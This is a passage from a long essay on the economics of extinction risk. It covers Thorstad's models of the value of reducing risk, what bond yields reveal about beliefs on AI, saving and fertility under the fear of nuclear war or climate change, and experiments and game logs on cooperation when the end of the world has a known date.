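The dead-anyway effect, as Pratt and Zeckhauser call it, can reverse when people care about their heirs and much of their wealth, such as their earning power, would be lost when they die. Breyer and Felder (2002) show this in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*. The heirs would then badly need whatever money was left. Extinction would kill the heirs too, which removes this reason for holding money back. The evidence from personal risks is mixed. Breyer and Felder mention a questionnaire study in which,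 contrary to the effect, most people offered more for a reduction in risk when the initial risk was small.

Reducing one danger can also be worth less to people who face another. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that a large background risk of death substantially lowers what a person would pay to reduce a particular risk to their life, while a small one has little effect. By the same logic, a defense against asteroids is worth much less if an engineered disease will probably kill everyone first.

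### Thorstad's result

Growiec and Prettner study what people will want to do, while the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asks how much good prevention would do. He gives every generation equal weight and still finds that a high risk of extinction does not necessarily strengthen the case for reducing that risk.

He starts from a model that the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) set out in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. Every century is worth $v$ if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The expected value of the future is then

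$$v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leave later risks alone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by $fr$. If it survives, it gets this century, worth $v$, and then a future worth $v(1-r)/r$, which add up to $v/r$. The expected gain is

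$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

If every century carries the same risk of extinction, halving this century's risk is worth the same amount whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty. Both gains are worth half a century. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century, because the same risk returns in the next.

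But the level of risk affects who receives the gain. A share $r$ of the total $fv$ arises in this century and the rest later, so people living in this century receive a fifth of the gain when the risk is 20% and a fiftieth when it is 2%. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on particular people, usually those alive now, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about ten times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. A high risk therefore strengthens the case for prevention if only this century's people count, but doesn't change it if everyone counts.

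Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty. He accepts that some preventive work may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. His result is also consistent with prevention being very valuable by ordinary standards, since a tenth of a century of all human life is a great deal.

He also tries assumptions more favorable to his opponents. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value stays constant but the risk falls by a tenth in every century, which would require extraordinarily durable institutions, the gain is five ninths of a century. In all these versions, the same proportional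 cut would be worth more if the initial risk were lower. In the original model, a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is also worth more when the initial risk is lower. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk gains half a century.

### If the danger lasts only a short time

Ord and many others who think the present risk is high expect it to be temporary. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord thinks that humanity is in unusual danger for the next century or few, and that the risk will then fall to a very low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils.

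Thorstad works out this case too. Let the risk be $r$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and a much lower $r_l$ in every century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ then gains

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The first term is always smaller than $v$. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future that follows. The second term can be enormous because that future can be very long. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, in multiples of $v$.

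| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(In one passage he gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16.) If the danger never ended, the same cut would be worth 0.1.

If only this century is dangerous, the second term is $frV_{\text{safe}}$, so a given proportional cut is worth twice as much when the risk is twice as high, as common sense suggests. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries, the second term is largest when $r=1/N$, which is 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten. Above that level, the term shrinks because humanity would probably die out in a later dangerous century even if it survived this one. In Thorstad's comparison, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a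 weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year might do better to enjoy the time left.

The same contrast applies over a few years. Suppose people can cut the chance of extinction over the next three years from 30% to 27%. They gain less than four months of expected human survival if the risk then stays at 11% a year, but about thirty years if it falls to 0.1% a year. Ord has the second case in mind when he writes, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, that the value of preventing a catastrophe in the near future grows in proportion to everything humanity might later achieve.

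The dispute is therefore mostly about what happens after the danger, and Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Those who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so Thorstad calculates that uniting all countries would give a government at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as such a country has now. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. Ord himself puts all natural risks at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential catastrophe of any kind.

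Thorstad also discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a time and then falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas people who fear engineered disease or AI think technology causes it. Safety research can also be dangerous, because the ability to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to deflect one toward it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which seems optimistic when each country would rather leave the cost to others.

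Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the danger because, he says, it raises too many questions for one article. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, relies heavily on that possibility. Nuclear war is a risk for as long as the weapons exist, so the cumulative chance of it grows each year. But superintelligence may be dangerous mainly when people first build it, and those who survive that transition need not face it again. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might even suppress the other dangers. The reply estimates, subjectively, a five or ten per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

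Even a small chance that the risk of extinction will fall permanently makes reducing the risk now much more valuable. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% a century for good and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 2.1 centuries of survival on average, some twenty times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Most of that value comes from the unlikely safe future, because it would last so much longer.

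Uncertainty about a constant hazard has a similar effect. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. As the reply to Thorstad mentions, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the 0.1% figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving those 10,000 years at about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is right.

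## Saving, careers and children under the fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI

The Cold War let economists test whether people who fear a catastrophe save less. In 1963, 89% of Americans polled rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war at fifty-fifty or worse, and in late 1981, 76% said war was likely within a few years. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) cites both polls and argues that economists had overlooked how such beliefs affect saving. People save mostly for their old age and their heirs, and a nuclear war could leave them with neither.

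Slemrod also calculates how much the risk of war should reduce saving. In his example, a person earns most of her income in the first thirty years of adult life and lives partly on savings for the next thirty, unless a war kills her between the two periods. If the chance of such a war rises from zero to 10%, the share of her earnings that she saves falls by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on how readily she moves spending from one period to the other. In the case with the largest fall, her saving drops from about 29% of her earnings to about 25%. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires should still save nearly as much as someone who sees no such risk.

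### American saving and the Doomsday Clock

No pollster had asked Americans the same question about nuclear war throughout the period, so Slemrod measured the threat with the Doomsday Clock. The editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. From 1948 to 1979, Americans privately saved about 10% of their income on average. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod found that the most alarming setting, two minutes to midnight, was associated with a saving rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the calmest, twelve minutes. That difference is large for a rate that rarely moved more than a point or two from its average, but Americans still kept up more than four-fifths of their saving in the most dangerous years.

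The evidence is limited because the editors moved the Clock only eight times in the thirty-two years of data. Anything else that changed at about the same times could have produced the same pattern. The Clock also stood further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod explains this by the growth of both arsenals, which meant a war would have killed more people. He tries a second measure that multiplies the danger shown by the Clock by the size of the Soviet arsenal. It fits the saving rate better but gives very different predictions. When the Clock went from nine minutes to four between 1979 and 1981, the Clock alone implied a fall in saving of 0.8 points, while the second measure implied a fall of 3.9.

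Slemrod did not consider the result conclusive. He kept that caveat in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), where he used an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found evidence of a large effect.

### Twenty countries in the early 1980s

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared fear of war with private saving from 1981 to 1984 in twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Gallup had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10, and Slemrod used the share who put it at 50% or more. In the United States, that share was 54.5% of those with an opinion, and the saving rate was 9.6%. In Greece, the share was 18.2% and the saving rate was 18.9%. But Switzerland and West Germany had saving rates of 18.9% and 11.7%, even though the share was about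 34% in both countries.

The table gives Slemrod's estimates of how much lower the saving rate is when the share expecting war is ten percentage points higher. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Version of the comparison | Fall in saving rate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of war alone | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Allowing for growth, age structure, pensions and work by older men | 4.1 | 0.5 |
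| The same, without the United States | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| The same, with every country counting equally | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The first three versions give more weight to larger countries. There is a case for this, since tiny Luxembourg had a saving rate of 34.5%, far above any other country's, and strongly affects an estimate that counts it as much as Japan. Still, the result is fragile, because it becomes insignificant when the weights change and rests on only twenty countries, with five other influences to allow for.

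The headline figure of 4.1 points is also too large to take literally. Suppose that ten more people in every hundred come to expect war, that their incomes are typical, and that the other ninety save as before. For the national saving rate to fall by 4.1 points, each of those ten would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Few people save that much, so most of them would have to run up large debts. The other ninety may also become somewhat more fearful and save less, which would make the figure more plausible. But the figure might also reflect some other national trait that goes with fear of war, such as a relaxed attitude to debt.

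Comparing people within one country avoids that problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years had already dropped from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. People who still feared nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down, and they planned to save less. This held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

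Even so, these people's fears were not randomly assigned. A gloomy or impulsive person may both dread war and spend freely, and surveys measure temperament only roughly. If fear of war had greatly reduced saving, Americans should have saved more after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their personal saving rate instead fell during the 1990s, though rising share prices gave households another reason to spend.

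These findings are also hard to apply to extinction because some of the people who saved less may have expected a nuclear war to ruin them rather than kill them. A nuclear war would destroy banks, factories and houses, so even a person who expected to survive one might see little point in saving.

### People who learn that they will die early

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a genetic test can show whether they have it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people with the same initial odds who later learned, from the test or from early symptoms, whether they carried the mutation. The carriers completed less education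 and job training. Inheritance of the mutation is random, so temperament and nationality are unlikely to explain the difference. Early symptoms could explain some of it, because they can make studying harder.

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, a companion paper by the same researchers, covers people at risk who, like most, had not taken the test. They were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as though they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it behaved quite differently. A serious chance of an early death therefore seems to change plans much less than near certainty does, and most people who worry about extinction from AI are far from certain of it.

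A carrier who expects to die early may still need to save for heirs and years of nursing care, while sudden extinction would remove both reasons to save. Her family and employer will accept her laboratory result as a reason to change her plans. Someone who cashes in a pension because of AI has only a disputed forecast to justify it, and their family will probably object.

### What interest rates can reveal

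If enough people saved less because they expected extinction, borrowers would have to compete for a smaller pool of savings, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would go up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that government bond prices should therefore reflect what investors believe about AI. Their simplest version uses a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

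$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\sigma$ measures how readily people shift spending from one time to another. An extinction hazard adds to $\rho$. Expected growth also raises the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which some economists think advanced AI could bring, gives 31%.

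A high interest rate could therefore reflect either hope or fear. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi call the two extremes "bliss" and "doom", and show that investors' expectations of one cannot be distinguished from expectations of the other using bond prices in their model, because extra money is useless to people who have died and almost useless to people who already have everything they want.

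The two beliefs differ greatly in scale, however. If every investor accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, real rates would rise by only about one percentage point. A 5% chance over a century would add about 0.05 points, too little to detect among ordinary market movements. A short period of high danger would mostly affect short loans. If investors saw a 30% chance of extinction over three years and a 0.1% chance each year afterwards, the yield on a three-year bond (the annual return from holding it until it is repaid) would rise by about twelve points, and the yield on a thirty-year bond by little more than one.

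Growth does not raise interest rates in every model that Chow and colleagues review. If people care only about how their income compares with their neighbors', or if AI keeps supplying new things worth buying, they may have no reason to save less as they get richer. Extinction risk raises rates in all of these models, provided that someone in the market expects it.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin explained on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* why the growth that Silicon Valley expected had still not shown up in interest rates.

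Rates then climbed, and by August 2026 the real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was around 3%, close to an eighteen-year high, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. The investors Reuters interviewed mostly blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mainly through expectations of growth, as The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution thinks even that estimate is too high. In Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*, he points out that the market-implied yield on ten-year bonds issued a decade later did not fall when AI shares slumped in November, which he takes as a sign that investors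 are worried about public debt.

None of these explanations involves extinction, and the yields do not suggest that investors expected it soon. If they had thought extinction likely within three years, two-year American government bonds should have yielded far more than ten-year bonds. In mid-November they yielded less, at about 4.85% compared with about 5.14%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026).

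Many things affect interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked bond yields around specific AI news: thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around the seventeen releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other thirteen.

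This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if faster progress brings either rapid growth or extinction closer. Taken at face value, it means that each release made investors expect slower growth, or think doom or bliss less likely. If the second explanation accounted for the whole effect, the average release would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, and all thirty together by 2.9. Their estimate would have had to start at 2.9% or higher, which is more than one in four over a decade. That seems too high for a market in which few people mention either possibility.

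Andrews and Farboodi also ran a direct test, comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones. Two bonds that mature in the same year both become worthless if humanity dies out first, so a change in the chance of extinction should move their prices by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, the ratio of the two prices changed around the releases, so investors must have revised some other belief as well, perhaps about inflation.

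Yields could also fall for other reasons. AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares and away from the workers who hold safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes the American government more likely to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this, because the cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around AI model releases. However, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall when a developer keeps a new model's weights private but rise when it publishes them.

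Investors seem to react to AI, but it is hard to infer a probability of extinction from their reactions. Low interest rates would not prove that they feel safe either. An investor who foresees a crash can get rich by betting on it, which moves prices toward her view, but one who foresees extinction can only spend more before it happens. Even a billionaire can spend only so much, so a well-informed minority might be right about extinction and barely affect bond prices.

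### Pensions, careers and bets on doom

Some AI safety researchers say they have stopped saving for old age. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts nothing into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar account. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still around at all. He might not need a pension in either case, so his answer does not show how much the prospect of extinction affects his saving.

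Economists who doubt such forecasts sometimes challenge the forecasters to bet. Because nobody can collect after extinction, the person who expects it has to receive the money first and repay it if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now leads. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030.

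Such a bet is really a loan, in this case at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A bank loan at a lower rate would be a better deal, since extinction would cancel that debt too. But banks want security or a steady income, and a borrower who sets the money aside as security cannot spend it. Someone who is right about the danger but expects extinction two years too early will also have to repay the debt, perhaps just before extinction. Betting against the shares of AI companies is no better, because the shares might rise sharply for years first, and if extinction came suddenly, the market would have no time to fall.

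The financial stakes are also modest for anyone who is unsure that extinction is coming. To a person who sees a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a loan at 5% feels like one at roughly 4%, because she might not live to repay it. That might justify a slightly bigger mortgage, but not much more. A person who gave humanity a 99% chance of dying within ten years would have reason to borrow all she could. Some people who believed the world would end on a particular date have chosen smaller sums before it over larger sums after it, but few people who fear AI are that certain.

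A pessimist about human survival may have reason to save something, but not necessarily as much as if nothing were wrong. One argument is that savings matter only if humanity survives, so even someone who puts the chance of survival at 5% should plan for that 5%. This is good advice about trying to stay alive, because nothing is lost if the attempt fails. But saving means giving up something now, whatever happens, for a benefit the saver will probably never receive. The argument works better for a small reserve than for a full pension, because reaching old age with nothing would be very bad, even if it is unlikely.

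For the same reasons, a person's pension is weak evidence of whether she expects extinction. Many people save nothing because they are poor, young or disorganized. Suppose that one person in a hundred expects extinction before retirement, that half of those people save nothing, and that 30% of everyone else also save nothing. Learning that someone has no savings would then raise the chance that she expects extinction from 1% to less than 2%. Having a pension is just as weak as evidence that someone doesn't expect extinction, because employers often enroll their staff automatically, and a person who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening should mostly keep saving.

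Some people who expect AI to transform the world have a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which AI does the work that people now do for wages, and the income goes to households in proportion to the wealth they held when the AI was invented. Households that expect this have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, and their competition to do so raises interest rates in the model. This is another reason not to read high interest rates as a sign of despair.

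Career choices are similarly hard to interpret. Long training is an investment, and the Huntington's carriers did less of it. In 2025, a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Forbes that she had feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. But she had gone to work for the Center for AI Safety, so she had not given up on the future. Other students may leave because they expect AI to make their degree worthless or because a start-up has offered them a job, and a university would record only that they had all left, not why.

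### Whether people have fewer children

For *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, from Finland to Nigeria. Three-quarters said that the future was frightening, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. At least 17% of respondents agreed that humanity is doomed but did not say they were hesitant to have children. Some may have thought doom was centuries away, and others may have agreed with the phrase to express anger at governments.

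Many of the respondents were years away from deciding whether to become parents, and hesitation at that age is a poor guide to what they will do later. Following people over time is more informative. *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (Lockwood, Powdthavee and Oswald, 2024) used a survey that returns to the same British households every year. People strongly committed to a green way of life were less likely to later have a child than people indifferent to it. But their commitment may have come before any thought of doom. Some people avoid having children to limit the strain on the planet, which is a different motive from fearing for the child's future.

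In 1957, one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War by the Doomsday Clock, the hands stood at two minutes to midnight. The American baby boom peaked that same year, at about 3.7 children per woman. By 1973 the Clock stood at twelve minutes, and the birth rate had fallen below two. This doesn't mean that the threat of annihilation makes people want babies, since contraception, women's employment and much else had changed in between. But any deterrent effect of the bomb was too weak to stop the boom. Just as many other influences could have affected the saving rate in those decades, which is a reason to be cautious about Slemrod's Clock results too.

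Theory gives less guidance about having children than about saving for a pension. A pension pays out only late in life, while parents enjoy a child's company from the start, so a shorter future takes away less of the benefit to them. But they may fear the harm to the child. If the risk of human extinction is 1% a year, there is about an 83% chance that it won't happen before a baby born today turns eighteen. For most of history, disease and hunger made a child's chance of reaching that age lower than 83%, and people still had children, though they had much less choice. Someone who expects extinction in thirty years might hurry to start a family, while another person might decide that thirty years is too short a life to give a child.

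## How people behave when the end has a date

People who feared nuclear war in the 1950s did not know when, or whether, it would come. If they had known the day, the way they treated one another might have changed even more than their saving did, because people keep many promises partly so that others will go on trusting them. Game theorists study this motive with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

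### Cooperation with and without a last round

Suppose two traders exchange goods every month, and each can either deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gets a reward, $R=3$. If both cheat, each gets $P=1$. If only one cheats, the cheat gets the temptation payoff, $T=5$, and the honest partner gets $S=0$. If they trade only once, a trader gets more by cheating whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner, and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. Two selfish traders therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by being honest.

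Now suppose that after every month there is a chance $\delta$ that they will trade again. Each stays honest until the other cheats, and then cheats for as long as they keep trading. A trader who stays honest can expect $R$ every month, while one who cheats gets $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Honesty is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

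With these payoffs the threshold is one half. At exactly that chance of continuing, honesty and cheating both bring an expected total of 6.

Anything that might end the trading lowers $\delta$, including human extinction. If extinction were the only danger, traders could stay honest at a hazard as high as 50% a month. An extinction hazard of 11% a year is only about 1% a month, so it would break up a partnership only if the chance of continuing was already close to the threshold. Even a large undated hazard therefore need not end cooperation. However, the threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating once brought 100 instead of 5, as it might in a winner-take-all race between AI developers, the chance of continuing would have to be 98% for traders to stay honest. Meeting the threshold also only makes cooperation possible, because two traders who expect each other to cheat will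 cheat however long they expect to trade.

If both traders know which month will be their last, neither has any future business to protect in that month, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they know that being honest the month before won't make the other trader honest in the last one, and they cheat then too. The same argument applies to every earlier month, back to the first. This is called backward induction, and in theory it prevents cooperation whether the end is one year away or a hundred.

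The argument assumes that each trader is certain the other is selfish and will reason the same way. In 1982, David Kreps and three other economists proved that a little doubt about this can be enough to restore cooperation for most of the game. If a selfish trader thinks her partner may be someone who stays honest until cheated, she does better by being honest too until the end is near.

### How far real players unravel

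*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested the theory on 390 students in Los Angeles, who played for money. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether a pair would continue. In the other half, students knew the number of rounds in advance. The table compares games with a three-quarters chance of continuing, which last four rounds on average, with games of exactly four rounds. It leaves out the first three games under each rule, when students were still learning.

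| Round | Cooperation when the game might stop after any round | Cooperation when the game stopped after round four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

Students who knew which round was the last cooperated in it about as rarely as students who met only once. They also cooperated less from the beginning than students who did not know when the rounds would end, although both groups could expect the same number of rounds.

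Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs, for which the formula gives thresholds of 54% and 45%. When the chance of continuing was 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), students played between 23 and 77 games each, and cooperation faded with experience wherever the chance of continuing was too low to support it.

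A third of Dal Bó's students cooperated in the first of four rounds, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in games with a known end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with up to thirty games per person. Players gradually settled on cooperating until a chosen round, or until their partner defected, and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round five is to defect in round four, so the chosen round slowly moves earlier as people gain experience. In eight-round games with a mild temptation to defect, cooperation collapsed in the last rounds but rose to nearly 90% in the first.

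Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because players can gain more from it, while the risk stays the same. Suppose a trader is choosing between staying honest until cheated and cheating from the start, and thinks her partner will do one or the other. With the payoffs above, she should begin honestly in a ten-round game if she thinks there is at least a one-in-seventeen chance that her partner is honest. In a four-round game she needs a one-in-five chance, and in a two-round game she needs to be certain. Embrey and colleagues compared a longer game with a strong temptation to cheat and a shorter one with a weak temptation, chosen so that players needed equal confidence in their partners to cooperate. First-round cooperation was about the same in both. If people found it hard to reason back through many rounds, the longer game should have had more cooperation.

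Thirty games may be too few to show when players stop defecting earlier and earlier. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection moved earlier for about a week and then stabilized. Thirty-six of the players almost never defected first, even though this cost them money every day from the second day on. Most of the others still cooperated for at least six of the ten rounds, presumably because they had a good chance of meeting one of the 36. Everyone knew when the experiment would end, but cooperation was still high at the start of games on the last day.

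If people behave this way outside the laboratory, a date thirty years off would do little harm to ordinary trust until near the end. But this comparison is optimistic, because misplaced trust does less harm in the laboratory. A cheated player loses a few cents and soon gets a new partner, while someone who lends out her savings in the world's last year might lose everything she had hoped to enjoy in that time.

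### A game world about to be deleted

Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, studied a richer world with a known end, the online fantasy game ArcheAge, in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. Before releasing the game, the developer ran an eleven-week test in Korea. When the test ended in February 2012, the developer deleted every character and everything they owned. The researchers obtained the full logs, which contain about 275 million records of 81,174 players.

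The researchers found no general breakdown, and the mix of activities did not change sharply as the end approached. They had expected players to spend their gold while it was still worth something, but players spent roughly the same share of their wealth each week. The language in public chat was slightly cheerful throughout, and it grew more cheerful among guild members.

Killing did increase. In ArcheAge, killing a character of one's own race counts as murder and is punished, but punishment matters little when the character is about to disappear. Murders were common at first, while players tried out the rules, then became rarer relative to permitted kills, and rose again in the last third of the test. In the final two weeks, 334 players committed at least one. Some had been killing all along, while one group murdered much more at the end. The researchers call these players outliers, and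 they were well under 1% of all participants. But a town of 80,000 people would not be calm if more than 300 of them committed murder within two weeks. A small minority can do great harm if nothing deters it, even when nearly everyone else behaves well.

On the last day, players who stayed to the end were much less likely than usual to improve their characters by completing quests, gaining levels or changing abilities. They sent more mail, formed more small groups and exchanged more items. They also made more goods by methods that might fail, since failure no longer had consequences for them. The study's title refers to a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

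This is weak evidence for Scheffler's conjecture that people's projects depend on a future for others, because Kang and colleagues found that players who quit before the end also stopped improving their characters on their last day. Those players had lost only their own stake in the game, not the collective afterlife, since the game world was going to continue without them. A player levels up mainly for her own later benefit, and losing that benefit explains why both groups stopped. A better test of the conjecture would be whether players stopped building things for others to use.

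The two groups differed more in how they treated other people. Killing was among the actions most likely to increase sharply on the last day of players who quit early, but it ranked only 48th among those who stayed until the deletion. People may behave better when everyone is losing the same thing at once, but the players who stayed probably liked the game and its community more, which could explain the difference on its own.

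The game is only a partial model of real life. The players had put weeks of real effort into their characters, and the logs record what they did, not what they say they would do. But nobody died, and the players had known from the start that the world was temporary. The developer had already run three such tests, and those who enjoyed the game could expect to play it again after its release. Their friendships could continue elsewhere. Killing in a fantasy game is also partly a sport, so the increase in killing may overstate what would happen in a real town. On the other hand, the players could have a pleasant last day in ArcheAge without anyone growing food or running a hospital. If farmers and nurses gave up their work as readily as the players gave up their quests, people would not survive for long, however peaceful the mood.

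### Five dollars before the Rapture

The ArcheAge players knew that their game's world would end, whereas followers of Harold Camping, an American radio host, believed that the real world would. Camping had calculated from the Bible that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven, and that everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed creation. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction, including on 2,000 billboards.

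A believer should put no value on money due after that date, since it would be useless both in heaven and amid the horrors on Earth. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used this to measure how sincere the belief was. On two Sundays in May 2011, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible class in California and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. Each person marked which amounts, up to $500, they would rather wait for. A coin toss decided whether the choice would count, and a ball drawn from a bag set the later amount. To wait, a perfectly patient person should want at least $10 if they give the prophecy a 50% chance, and at least $25 if they give it an 80% chance.

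For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Christ to return soon but believe that nobody can know the date. The analysis covers 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists. Half of the Adventists were willing to wait for $7 or less. All but one of the Family Radio followers preferred $5 at once to any later sum on offer, and the other wanted $200 to wait. After allowing for ordinary impatience, the researchers calculate that a typical follower must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

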